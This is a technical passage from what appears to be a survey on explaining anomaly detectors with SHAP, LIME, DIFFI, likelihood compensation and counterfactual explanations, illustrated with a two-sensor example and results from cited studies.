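With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations of present and absent features, or 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any model, evaluates only a sample of these. For each combination, it keeps the observed values of the present features, fills in the absent ones from a set of reference rows called the background data, and averages the resulting scores. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this average from which features were present, coded as ones and zeros.

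LIME fits the same kind of regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression covers all combinations and gives each one with k features present the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten features, a combination with one feature present weighs 70 times as much as one with five. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that most combinations therefore contribute little, so KernelSHAP can concentrate on those that matter most.

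This still takes a lot of computation. Takeishi and Kawahara sampled 2n + 2,048 combinations for n features, the number recommended in Lundberg's software. With 30 features and 200 background rows, the detector has to run about 420,000 times to explain one reading.

Sampling adds random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) gives ways to detect when the estimates have converged and to calculate their uncertainty. But KernelSHAP usually also fills in the absent features as if they were independent of the present ones, and more sampling doesn't correct the error this causes. For the reading (0, 3), KernelSHAP with this assumption converges to (−1, 24), while Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP gives (7, 16). The uncertainty interval reflects only sampling error, so it can be narrow around −1 even though the value under their definition is 7.

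### The choice of background data

The background data can change the attribution more than sampling error does. Suppose the background is a single normal reading of (2, 2), taken when the machine was warm. The score is 4.4 with neither sensor known, 11.1 with only sensor 1 known, 9.4 with only sensor 2 known, and 25 with both known. The attribution is (11.1, 9.4). Sensor 1 now gets the larger share because its value in (0, 3) is so low compared with a warm machine. If the background is instead a reading of (−2, −2) from a cold machine, the attribution becomes (−15.6, 36.1).

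Because of the additivity axiom, an attribution computed against many background rows is the average of the attributions computed against each row separately. The (−1, 24) in the table is therefore an average over all normal readings, and sensor 1 would rank first against some of them. An average over a whole year can be a poor reference for a machine that has been running hot all day.

Takeishi and Kawahara measured how much the choice of background data matters. They took normal readings, shifted one feature by one to two standard deviations (or flipped it, in a binary data set), and noted its rank. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the altered feature's rank, so a score of 1 means it always came first. One version of KernelSHAP used the centres of eight clusters of training data as the background, and another used the eight training readings closest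 to the anomaly.

Using the closest readings improved the result in 20 of 24 combinations of data set and detector and raised the average from 0.39 to 0.60. The four exceptions were all on the binary data set, where using them made no difference for three detectors and lowered the result for the fourth from 0.78 to 0.09.

### Autoencoders and reconstruction errors

For an autoencoder, one could run KernelSHAP directly on the total reconstruction error. Antwarg, Mindlin Miller and colleagues tried this in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* and found that the most important features were mostly the ones with the largest errors. They preferred a method that also explains where these errors come from:

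1. Sort the features by reconstruction error and keep the largest until they cover a chosen share of the total, such as 80%.
2. For each of these features, use KernelSHAP to find which other features pushed its reconstructed value up or down.
3. Compare each push with the true value. Features that pushed the reconstruction away from the true value contribute to the anomaly, and features that pushed it towards the true value offset it.

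In one example, a 30-year-old with no other illnesses receives a large amount of painkillers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true amount is 1, but the autoencoder reconstructs 0.01. The patient's age, clean medical history and previous prescription five days earlier all lowered the reconstruction, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident raised it. An expert who sees this might well decide that the prescription is legitimate.

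The method can also expose smearing, as in the PCA reconstruction of (0, 3), where both sensors had equally large errors. If the background is the mean, KernelSHAP attributes sensor 1's reconstructed value entirely to sensor 2. The engineer learns that sensor 1 looks wrong only because sensor 2 is high, which a contribution plot doesn't show. But the calculation would be the same if sensor 1 were stuck and the machine really were hot.

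Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with six features, two of which were sums of other features. They built autoencoders by hand to match these sums exactly and altered one of the sums in each of 5,000 rows. The explanation was missing a feature in seven cases, and using a larger background set fixed all seven.

That success shows that the method finds the broken relation, but the experiment did not test whether it finds the altered feature. When X₅ was changed in the relation X₅ = X₁ + X₂, an explanation counted as correct if it named X₁, X₂ and X₅.

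They also replaced features in two real data sets with random noise, and SHAP ranked the noise lower than LIME did. In another test, they changed the features named in an explanation to either the feature's mean or the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured how far the anomaly score fell. The table shows the mean score of 400 anomalies before and after the change.

| Data and new value | Before | SHAP's features | LIME's features | Random features |
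|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, mean | 0.0252 | 0.0173 | 0.0189 | 0.0181 |
| Credit cards, reconstruction | 0.0252 | 0.0173 | 0.0187 | 0.0182 |
| Network attacks, mean | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0023 | 0.0017 |
| Network attacks, reconstruction | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

SHAP did best in every row, but its advantage over random features was small on the credit card data. Changing SHAP's features reduced the anomaly score there by 31%, compared with 28% for random features. Changing LIME's features reduced it less than changing random ones. Antwarg and colleagues write that changing SHAP's features significantly reduced the score on both data sets with either kind of replacement, but for network attacks, replacing them with the mean raised the score.

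In the user study, at a large car manufacturer, the autoencoder processed 15,000 warranty claims with 1,000 features each, and experts received the 114 most anomalous claims with explanations. In over 85% of these, the first one to three features explained why the claim was anomalous. Four experts said in interviews that the explanations helped them see where to start and were most useful for complicated claims, though the display took them a day to get used to. The paper describes no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much faster or better the explanations made the experts' work.

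Takeishi argued that KernelSHAP's independence assumption makes little sense for reconstruction errors, because a detector based on them only works if the features depend on one another. The assumption is unnecessary for PCA, because its probabilistic version treats the data as Gaussian, which gives an exact formula for the distribution of any absent features given the others. Takeishi used this formula to compute the expected reconstruction error for each combination of present features, and estimated the Shapley values by sampling orders in which to add the features.

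In 957 trials with car specifications, Takeishi set one feature to its largest value in the test data. The altered feature had the largest Shapley value in 48% of trials and the largest raw error in 32%. It ranked among the top three by Shapley value in 80% of trials and by raw error in 61%. When Takeishi used the smallest value instead, the altered feature ranked first by Shapley value in 48% of trials and by raw error in 27%. On ten real anomaly detection data sets, Shapley values and raw errors were often nearly interchangeable, with median correlations between 0.76 and 0.98.

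With only two sensors, there is no third to help identify which one is anomalous, so the improvement almost disappears. For (0, 3), Takeishi's method changes the squared errors from 2.25 each to 2.06 and 2.24.

### Moving absent features to where the score is lowest

Conditional distributions are rarely as easy to compute as they are in PCA. Takeishi and Kawahara add that estimating them near an anomaly is unrealistic, because an anomaly usually lies outside the data used for the estimate. They also object to fixed reference values, since a good replacement for one sensor's value depends on the other sensors' readings. Their own rule needs no conditional distribution or background data, only a detector whose score changes smoothly enough for an optimizer to minimize it.

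Solving a separate minimization for every combination of features would take too long. The method therefore solves one for each single feature, plus one with all features absent, and averages the solutions to approximate the rest. This makes it practical for data with a few hundred features.

They also add a penalty that keeps absent features close to their observed values. The penalty divides each movement by the observed value, so a feature close to zero, which is the mean in standardized data, can hardly move. For a reading of (0.01, 3), with the penalty at their usual setting, sensor 2 would get nearly the whole score, much as with mean replacement, so a sensor stuck at its usual value is still hard to find. The (8, 17) in the table only appears without the penalty.

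In the tests with one altered feature, Takeishi and Kawahara's rule had an average mean reciprocal rank of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP with nearby background readings. It did better than the other Shapley-based methods in most settings, but not reliably. On one set of network attacks with a Gaussian mixture as the detector, it reached only 0.56, while scoring each feature by itself reached 0.87. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore suggest combining several methods.

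For real anomalies, the responsible features were unknown, so the feature that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups served as a substitute. The results were much less consistent. This is expected because a feature that is typical of a whole group of anomalies need not explain each one.

### Isolation forests, TreeSHAP and DIFFI

Shapley values are faster to calculate for tree-based detectors. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced an algorithm, now known as TreeSHAP, that computes exact Shapley values for trees in polynomial time. TreeSHAP sends the observation down each tree. When a split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training points that took it.

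TreeSHAP's Shapley values are exact only for its own way of handling absent features. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the branch weights implicitly treat the splitting variable as independent of the others, which is not always true. TreeSHAP was meant to approximate conditional replacement, but the approximation can be inaccurate when sensors are correlated.

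For isolation forests, the meaning of a contribution's sign also depends on which number TreeSHAP splits. *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions* (Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) applies TreeSHAP to the path length, which is the depth at which a point ends up plus a correction for any other points in the same leaf. In the paper's example on types of glass, the average path length is 13.56 and outliers have lower values, so a negative contribution makes a point more anomalous.

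The contributions are measured in splits, so they don't add up to the usual anomaly score, 2^(−h/c), which is a curved function of the average path length h. With subsamples of 256 points, shortening the path from 12 splits to 8 raises the score by 0.14, and shortening it from 8 to 4 raises it by 0.18. The curve is gentle enough that explaining the path length will usually rank the features the same way as explaining the score. The signs are reversed, however, so a negative contribution means that the feature shortens the path and raises the score.

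*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) presents the curved score and then an additive SHAP formula. The formula is meant to show auditors the main driver of each alarm "in plain terms". But if the SHAP values come from TreeSHAP on path lengths, an auditor who looks for the largest positive value will pick the feature that made the transaction look most normal.

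Like the Mahalanobis split of (2, −2), SHAP also doesn't show whether two features are unusual separately or only in combination. Visser and colleagues built two data sets with outliers around (0, 1). In the first, normal points lay only around (1, 0), so either feature was enough to recognize an outlier. In the second, normal points also lay around (0, 0) and (1, 1), so only the combination was unusual. SHAP gave similar attributions for both. Adding a Shapley term for each pair of features distinguished them. The pair term was negative in the first data set, where the features were redundant, and positive in the second.

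Carletti and colleagues developed a cheaper alternative for isolation forests called DIFFI (Depth-based Isolation Forest Feature Importance). To explain one anomaly, DIFFI follows it down each tree and gives every feature on its path the amount

1/h − 1/h_max,

where h is the depth at which the point ends up in that tree and h_max is the depth limit. With a limit of 8, each split on a path of length 2 earns its feature 0.375, and splits on a path of length 8 earn nothing. DIFFI then divides each feature's total by the number of times the feature appeared, because some features come up more often by chance. A harmless feature on a short path gets the same credit as the one that isolated the point. Over many trees, though, the important feature should appear on short paths more consistently.

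On artificial data with two relevant features and four noise features, DIFFI and SHAP both ranked the right features first for every anomaly that the forest detected. DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per explanation and SHAP 0.221. Carletti and colleagues then tested both methods on headlamp glass, which they expected to differ from window glass in its barium and aluminium content. DIFFI ranked these two features first for most samples, while SHAP ranked barium first and magnesium second.

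They count this in DIFFI's favour, but whether it is an advantage depends on what the explanation is for. The expectation came from how headlamps are made, and the forest may well have used magnesium. Visser and colleagues later trained their own forest on the same data and also found magnesium to be highly important for headlamp glass. There, SHAP did slightly better than DIFFI at ranking barium and aluminium above the other features, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.81. Adding pair terms raised it to 0.96.

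How other shortcuts weight the splits seems to matter. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) compares the number of points before and after each split on the anomaly's path, which takes roughly 800 steps for a forest of 100 trees with subsamples of 256. Diop tested a simpler vote that gives more weight to splits near the top of a tree. It scored 0.498 and 0.499 on two kinds of artificial anomaly, no better than random guessing. This vote is different from DIFFI, but its failure shows that reading an isolation forest's own paths doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

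A good explanation also can't make up for a weak detector. In *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, Hoang (2026) used SHAP on an isolation forest that monitored simulated access to patient records. The explanations pointed to staff from other providers who opened records outside normal hours, a plausible warning sign. But the forest found only about 23% of the inserted anomalies in the simpler of the two data sets.

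### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers often describe the choice between marginal and conditional replacement as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". For example, suppose a detector's score is x₂², so it ignores sensor 1, and both sensors read 3. The score is 9 and the normal average is 1, so SHAP has 8 points to divide. Marginal replacement gives sensor 1 no points and sensor 2 all 8, which correctly shows that the detector doesn't use sensor 1.

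Conditional replacement gives (2.6, 5.4). Sensor 1 gets almost a third of the points because when it reads 3, sensor 2 is probably high as well. This is reasonable as a description of the data but wrong as a description of the detector. It also breaks the dummy axiom if we take "never adds anything" to mean that the detector never uses the feature. Takeishi and Kawahara mention this as a known objection to conditional replacement. The objection is serious for a bank that wants to know whether its detector uses a customer's postcode.

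The main argument against marginal replacement is that it runs the detector on combinations of readings that hardly ever occur. For example, a sensor 2 reading of 1.5 is quite ordinary, but if we pair it with random normal values of sensor 1, 35% of the pairs exceed the alarm threshold of 9.21. If we use only values of sensor 1 that fit a sensor 2 reading of 1.5, less than 1% do. A marginal attribution therefore depends heavily on how the detector scores combinations that the machine would almost never produce.

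Marginal replacement is better for checking which inputs a detector uses. Conditional replacement is more useful for finding which reading doesn't fit the others, because it can assign part of the score to a sensor that is at its mean when the other readings suggest it should be high. It requires a good model of normal data, but some detectors already contain one, such as a Gaussian mixture or probabilistic PCA, which makes the conditional distributions much easier to obtain.

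For other detectors, a practical compromise is to use a background of normal readings close to the anomaly, since they reflect at least some of the correlations. But the search for close readings normally uses all the features, including the faulty one. If sensor 2 has drifted to 3 on a machine at its usual temperature, the closest normal readings will come from times when the machine was warm. As the reading of (2, 2) showed, this background can make SHAP rank the healthy sensor first.

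## Does LIME describe the anomaly or only the model around it?

SHAP compares an anomaly with readings that may lie far from it. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is meant to describe how the model behaves near the anomaly. But the region around an anomaly contains almost no real data, so the description may have little to do with what is unusual about the reading.

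### From samples to slopes

LIME explains one observation in five steps:

1. Draw random points near the observation, often about 1,000.
2. Run the detector on each of them.
3. Give each point a weight that falls with its distance from the observation. A setting called the width controls how quickly it falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, with a penalty that sets the least useful coefficients to zero.
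5. Read the remaining coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, the fit minimizes

Σ_n π(x_n) · [ s(x_n) − β₀ − Σ_i β_i x_ni ]² + ν Σ_i |β_i|,

where s is the anomaly score, π the weight and ν the strength of the penalty. Much of the later work on LIME concerns the fourth step. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, discusses decision trees as a replacement for the linear model. LIME also expects a function that returns a probability, as a classifier does. For an autoencoder, *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) applies it to the reconstruction error instead.

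If the points lie close to the observation and the penalty is small, LIME's coefficients are the slopes of the score. For the two-sensor detector, these are (2x₁ − 1.6x₂) / 0.36 and (2x₂ − 1.6x₁) / 0.36, or about (−13.3, 16.7) for the reading (0, 3). The score falls if sensor 1 rises or sensor 2 drops. This is useful if sensor 1 is stuck, because its coefficient is large even though its reading is at the mean, whereas SHAP with mean replacement gave it an attribution of zero.

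However, a slope isn't a contribution. Multiplying each slope by the sensor's distance from its mean gives 0 and 50, which add up to twice the score. The slopes also don't depend on whether the reading is an anomaly. The reading (0, 0.5) is ordinary, with a score of 0.7 and slopes of (−2.2, 2.8). On a chart that rescales the largest bar to 1, as many do, its explanation would look identical to that of (0, 3).

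### An almost empty neighbourhood

Only about seven in a million normal readings fall within half a standard deviation of (0, 3). The Mahalanobis score still varies smoothly in this region, but other detectors' scores may not. Suppose an isolation forest was trained on readings in which sensor 2 never exceeded 4. It has no splits on sensor 2 above 4, so around a reading of (0, 6) the score doesn't change with sensor 2. If LIME samples narrowly around that reading, it gives sensor 2 a coefficient of zero, and only sensor 1 can get a nonzero one.

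A larger width would reach the splits, but nobody has a good rule for choosing the width. According to *s-LIME* (2022), LIME's version for tables uses a width of 0.75 "with no further explanation", and changing it can drastically change the result. In tests on a random forest that classified wines, some widths produced a linear model whose coefficients were all zero. *GLIME* (2023) found that small widths also make LIME unstable on images, because most samples get such tiny weights that the estimate converges slowly.

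*GLIME* adds that LIME's samples are often far from the observation, and weighting can't fully make up for that. In the two-sensor example, suppose LIME draws its points around the mean (0, 0) with variance 1 and uses Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1. The weighted points then centre on (0, 1.5), halfway to the reading, and the slopes come out at (−6.7, 8.3), half their true size. If the weights have a standard deviation of 3, the slopes shrink to (−1.3, 1.7). The ratio between the two slopes stays the same because the score is quadratic and the mean is at zero. With a more complicated detector, the ranking could change too.

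*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tests LIME on a random forest that separates two crescent-shaped classes. The boundary between the classes changes direction, but LIME gave similar slopes at three scattered points. It had captured the overall shape of the boundary rather than the part near each point.

The result also varies with the random seed. With 1,000 points drawn one standard deviation around (0, 3), each slope typically varies by about 0.4 between runs, and with 100 points by about 1.2. This variation is harmless for a smooth function of two variables, but detectors with jumps and dozens of features need many more samples. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies random sampling as the main source of LIME's instability. It describes an alternative that uses only real training points, which gives the same answer every time but may fit badly where such points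 are rare. Anomalies lie in such regions almost by definition, so the alternative is unsuitable for them.

### ACE: from slopes to contributions

A feature with a small weight can still account for much of a score if its value is extreme. In *ACE*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature with a weight of 0.01 and a value of 1,000. It contributes 10 points to a score of 50, but a ranking by weight would put it near the bottom. They worry about this in cybersecurity because attackers can push features that hardly mattered in the training data to extreme values.

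Their Anomaly Contribution Explainer (ACE) fits a linear model around the anomaly, as LIME does, then multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. ACE turns negative products into values near zero and rescales the rest into percentages. A variant called ACE-KL adds a term that favours uneven percentages, so that a few features stand out to an analyst. For (0, 3), sensor 1's product is zero, so sensor 2 gets nearly 100%. ACE therefore again gives almost no weight to a sensor stuck at its mean.

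The published settings also make ACE less local than it seems. It samples continuous features with a variance of 0.01 but penalizes squared coefficients with a strength of 1, so the penalty dominates the fit. For (0, 3), the formula gives coefficients of about (−0.1, 6.9) instead of (−13.3, 16.7). When the penalty dominates, each coefficient is roughly proportional to the feature's value, so the feature's contribution is roughly proportional to the value squared. On standardized data, ACE would rank features much as their z-scores do.

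That may be part of why ACE did well in its first test. Zhang and colleagues used an autoencoder to detect anomalies in simulated logs of employees' web use. They raised the values of five of the twelve features, chosen at random. ACE's percentages were closer to the true ones than those from LIME or the autoencoder's own errors. ACE also identified the responsible feature on three days with labelled insider attacks.

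On real network traffic, the explanation listed unusually long connections and a large number of ports at one address. The long connections were harmless, but the ports led to the discovery of a network scan that nobody had labelled. This is good evidence that such a list can help an analyst, though it comes from a couple of hand-picked cases.

The last test used four malicious Android apps, each described by 122 yes-or-no features coded as 1 and −1. Flipping the ten features that ACE ranked highest greatly lowered the anomaly score of all four apps. Flipping ten random features raised it, and flipping LIME's top ten raised it even more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LIME is unsuitable for the task, but they also suspect that the problem was using its weights without checking whether each feature was 1 or −1. Flipping a feature from −1 to 1 raises the score if its weight is positive,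 so an analyst who took the signs into account would not have flipped those features.

### When the anomaly is a wrong prediction

Many monitoring systems predict one quantity from the others, rather than scoring a whole reading, and raise an alarm when the prediction is far off. For the two sensors, the best prediction of sensor 2 from sensor 1 is 0.8x₁, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.6. For the reading (0, 3), the prediction is 0 and the observed value is 3, so the error is five standard deviations, which again gives 25 when squared.

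An engineer might use LIME or SHAP to explain the error f(x) − y, where f(x) is the model's prediction and y is the observed value. But LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the inputs the same attribution whatever y was. Idé and Abe (2023) prove this in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* and call such methods deviation-agnostic.

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up slopes along the straight line from a baseline x⁰ to the observation x:

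IG_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x⁰ + α(x − x⁰) ) dα.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), where x⁰ is the baseline. For the squared Mahalanobis distance of (0, 3), using the mean as the baseline gives (0, 25), the same as the Mahalanobis split. Averaging over all normal readings as baselines gives (−1, 24), the same as SHAP with marginal replacement. Idé and Abe prove that this averaged version matches the Shapley values up to second-order terms for any smooth model, and the Mahalanobis score has no higher-order terms.

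The proofs are short:

- **LIME.** The linear model now has to fit f(x_n) − y, where y is the same number for every sampled point. Subtracting a constant from all the targets lowers the intercept β₀ by that constant and leaves the slopes unchanged. The penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, so it makes no difference.
- **Shapley values.** If the inputs in a group S are known, the expected error is the expected prediction minus y. A Shapley value averages differences between two such expectations, one with input i known and one without. Since y appears in both, it cancels.
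- **Integrated gradients.** Subtracting y from f doesn't change the derivative of f with respect to any input.

In the two-sensor example, LIME's coefficient for sensor 1 is 0.8 whether sensor 2 reads 3, −3 or a normal 0. Sensor 1's Shapley value and integrated gradient (with the mean as the baseline) are 0 in all three cases, because sensor 1 is at its mean.

### Which error do the theorems cover?

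Idé and Abe's conclusion that these methods "cannot be a viable solution for anomaly attribution" is too broad, because their proofs depend on using the signed error. Their own anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of y, which for Gaussian noise of constant variance is a rescaled squared error plus a constant. That score would be more natural to explain, and the theorems don't apply to it.

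The slopes of the squared error (f(x) − y)² are

2 (f(x) − y) · ∂f/∂x_i.

Every slope is multiplied by the same factor, so LIME's ranking of the inputs still doesn't depend on y, at least when LIME samples narrowly. But the slopes are larger when the error is larger, and they change sign when the error does.

Shapley values change more. Expanding the square gives f² − 2yf + y², and only the last term cancels. By additivity, an input's Shapley value for the squared error is its value for f² minus 2y times its value for f. If sensor 1 reads 1, its Shapley value for the squared error is −1.6y. That is −4.8 when sensor 2 reads 3, because sensor 1's raised reading makes the high reading easier to predict, and +4.8 when sensor 2 reads −3.

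The theorems also don't cover detectors that score the whole reading, such as LOF or an isolation forest, because these have no separate y. For the signed error, a user can recover some of the missing information by hand. For example, if the prediction is too low and an input has a positive slope, raising that input would reduce the error. Antwarg and colleagues' method for autoencoders similarly checks whether each input pushes a reconstructed value toward or away from the true value.

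### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, proposed an attribution that does depend on y. It is the smallest change δ to the inputs that would make the observed y likely, which resembles the search for a counterfactual. The method minimizes

[ y − f(x + δ) ]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σ_i δ_i² + ν Σ_i |δ_i|,

where σ² is the variance of the prediction error. The first term makes y fit the prediction. The second keeps the changes small, and the third sets the least useful ones to zero. It needs only queries to the model and some test data to estimate σ², not the training data.

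For (0, 3), with λ = 1 and ν = 0, the answer is δ = 2.4. So sensor 1 would have had to read 2.4 for sensor 2's value to be reasonably likely. With no penalty, δ would be 3.75, which makes the prediction exactly 3.

However, the method can only correct the inputs. If sensor 2 has drifted and sensor 1 is fine, it still reports a correction of 2.4 to sensor 1. Idé and Abe reply that y doesn't have to be exactly right, because the method allows for noise. If y is wrong by far more than the noise, they consider the problem ill-posed for any method. But an ordinary sensor fault can make y that wrong, and a user can't tell from the error alone whether it has.

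A follow-up paper, *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), compares the methods on a function with known answers, f(x) = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂). At the point (0.5, 0) the prediction is 0, so an observed y of 0 is normal and a y of 1 or −1 is anomalous.

| Observed y | Likelihood compensation | LIME | Shapley values | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Integrated gradients from (0, 1) |
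|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.17, 0) | (−6.3, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−0.67, 2.67) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−6.3, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−0.67, 2.67) |
| −1 | (0.17, 0) | (−6.3, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−0.67, 2.67) |

Only likelihood compensation distinguishes the normal case from the two anomalies. Integrated gradients even changes which input matters most when the baseline changes.

The difference is smaller on real data. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe measured how far the other methods agreed with likelihood compensation on the five largest outliers in each of three data sets, which covered Boston house prices, California house prices and diabetes progression. For the top quarter of the inputs, LIME's agreement was 0.80, 1.00 and 0.90, where 1 means the same inputs every time. The signs matched less often, at 0.68, 0.48 and 0.85.

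That pattern makes sense because likelihood compensation follows the model's slopes to find its correction, and changing an input that hardly affects the prediction can't correct the prediction much. LIME may therefore be good enough for finding which inputs to look at, but much worse for finding the direction in which they were off. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, since nobody knew which inputs were responsible. Attribution methods don't always agree, either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

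The signs of the corrections make the results easier to read. For one Boston outlier, the correction to the number of rooms was negative, meaning that the homes had too many rooms for such a low price. In one California district, households were unusually large, but every method except the z-score gave household size almost no weight because it is only weakly related to house prices. Likelihood compensation gave the largest correction to income, which was too low for the value of the homes.

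Such a correction can be mistaken for advice. In the diabetes data, the follow-up found a patient whose body-mass index was too high for how little the disease had progressed. Idé and Abe write that the patient would have looked normal if "a little skinnier", and that such scores provide actionable insights into how to improve a situation. But this patient was doing unusually well. Losing weight would make the record more typical, which isn't a medical goal.

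### An office building in India

The most practical test of likelihood compensation was in an office building in India, where a commercial model predicted electricity use from twelve inputs describing the weather and the time. Idé and colleagues had a month of hourly data but no access to the model's workings or training data. The predictions were far off on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October, and the managers wanted to know why.

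Idé and colleagues computed one correction per day from that day's 24 readings. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and to the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays, so the building had used electricity as it would on a weekend. The 19th was a national holiday, as was 2 October. The equipment was probably fine, and the model had no information about holidays.

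LIME showed little more than the same weekly pattern throughout the month, as one would expect if its attributions don't depend on y. The z-scores mostly tracked the weather. Idé and colleagues couldn't run SHAP because it needs reference data they didn't have.

The professionals involved valued the result, and IBM later turned the method into a product. But the evidence is limited to two events in one building, and no one tested how quickly people would have found the holidays by looking at a calendar. The method narrowed the search to the type of day. No attribution could have named the holiday, because it wasn't among the inputs, so people had to identify it themselves.

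### Adding uncertainty, and testing against a known source

At the start of the project, ten professionals told the IBM team that they most wanted anomaly diagnosis and a measure of uncertainty in forecasts. Idé and Abe's follow-up, generative perturbation analysis (GPA), also measures uncertainty in the attributions. It treats the correction δ as unknown, with a probability distribution. Before y is observed, small corrections are more likely than large ones, and the observed y then shifts the distribution. For (0, 3), with Gaussian noise and λ = 1, the correction to sensor 1 would be 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

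An input that barely affects the prediction gets a wide curve around zero, so users can see that its score means little. BayLIME, an earlier method that adds uncertainty to LIME, gives every input a curve of the same width, which depends only on the method's settings. But GPA computes each curve while holding the other corrections at their best values, so if either of two inputs could explain the error equally well, both curves will look narrower than they should.

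Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, tested these methods on simulated data with a known fault. In the simulation, X₁ and X₃ influence X₂, which influences the target Y. The researchers added a large disturbance to X₁, which spread to X₂ and Y and led to a large prediction error. They repeated this 50 times and checked which variable each method ranked first.

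When the disturbance entered at X₁, LIME, averaged integrated gradients, likelihood compensation, GPA and z-scores almost never ranked X₁ first, and mostly chose X₂. Yokoyama and colleagues' own method, which first estimates a causal graph, ranked X₁ highest. They say the other methods failed because X₂ alone is enough to predict Y. A model that predicts Y well will rely mainly on X₂, so changing X₂ is the easiest way to correct the prediction.

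## How do counterfactual explanations turn an anomaly into a normal case?

Counterfactual explanations apply the idea behind likelihood compensation to the anomaly score. The explanation is the difference between the anomaly and a nearby reading that the detector would classify as normal.

### The search problem and its criteria

Let s be the anomaly score, τ the threshold and d a measure of distance. The basic counterfactual for an anomaly x is the point x′ that solves

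minimize d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) ≤ τ.

Many methods replace the condition with a penalty and minimize d(x, x′) + λ · max(0, s(x′) − τ), where a larger λ puts more weight on getting below the threshold. Gradient descent can then search for x′ if the score is smooth. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), most existing methods are heuristics, so they may return a point that is close to the anomaly but not the closest.

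Researchers mostly judge the results by six criteria:

- Validity means that the score of x′ really is below the threshold.
- Proximity means that x′ is close to x.
- Sparsity means that only a few features differ.
- Plausibility means that x′ could be a real normal observation. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) takes this to mean that its values lie within the observed range and that no outlier detector flags it.
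- Actionability means that x′ changes only features that someone is able to change.
- Diversity applies when a method returns several counterfactuals, and means that they differ from one another.

Running the detector once on a counterfactual shows whether it is valid, and proximity and sparsity are simple to calculate. Plausibility is much harder to check because it depends on the distribution of normal data, which the detector only estimates. Proximity and plausibility also conflict. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Sulem, Donini and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a spike. The smallest change that stops the alarm leaves much of the spike in place, but a realistic version of the series would have no spike.

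### Three ways to repair the same reading

In the two-sensor example, a reading counts as normal if x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂² is at most 0.36 × 9.21 = 3.32. If sensor 1 stays at 0, x₂² must fall to 3.32, so sensor 2 must read about 1.82. If sensor 2 stays at 3, sensor 1 must rise to about 2.12. The shortest path to a normal reading changes both sensors.

| Sensors that may change | Counterfactual for (0, 3) | Distance from (0, 3) |
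|---|---|---|
| Only sensor 2 | (0, 1.82) | 1.18 |
| Only sensor 1 | (2.12, 3) | 2.12 |
| Both | (0.54, 2.22) | 0.95 |

All three answers are valid, but they point to different sensors. The first suggests that sensor 2 reads too high and the second that sensor 1 reads too low. The third suggests that both are somewhat off, which is probably the least likely of the three faults.

Which normal reading is closest depends on how we measure distance. The table uses Euclidean distance. If we add up the absolute changes instead, the closest is (0, 1.82), with a total change of 1.18 compared with 1.32 for (0.54, 2.22). It is also the closest by Mahalanobis distance, because the shortest path to the threshold then leads straight towards the mean. None of these distances takes into account which sensor is more likely to fail.

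Whether changing sensor 1 alone is enough also depends on the threshold. With sensor 2 at 3, the lowest score that changing sensor 1 can reach is 9, just below the current threshold. If the company lowered the threshold to 5.99, which 95% of normal readings stay below, no value of sensor 1 would be enough, and sensor 1 would no longer be listed as a possible single repair even though the machine had not changed.

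If the score is continuous, the closest normal point always lies on the threshold, which is a bigger weakness for anomalies than for most classifier decisions. In the example, all three counterfactuals score 9.21, so they are more unusual than 99% of normal readings. If sensor 2 has drifted on a machine at its usual temperature, its true value is around 0, but the closest counterfactual lowers the reading only to 2.22. An engineer who took this change of 0.78 for the size of the drift would greatly underestimate it.

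One remedy is to require a lower score. With a target of 2, the average for normal readings, the closest counterfactual moves to (0.73, 1.31). But this only helps if low scores indicate normal data. For some detectors they don't, as Bouman and Heskes showed for autoencoders. For example, if PCA keeps only the direction in which both sensors rise equally, the closest point to a reading of (0, 30) with zero reconstruction error is (15, 15), where both sensors are 15 standard deviations above their means.

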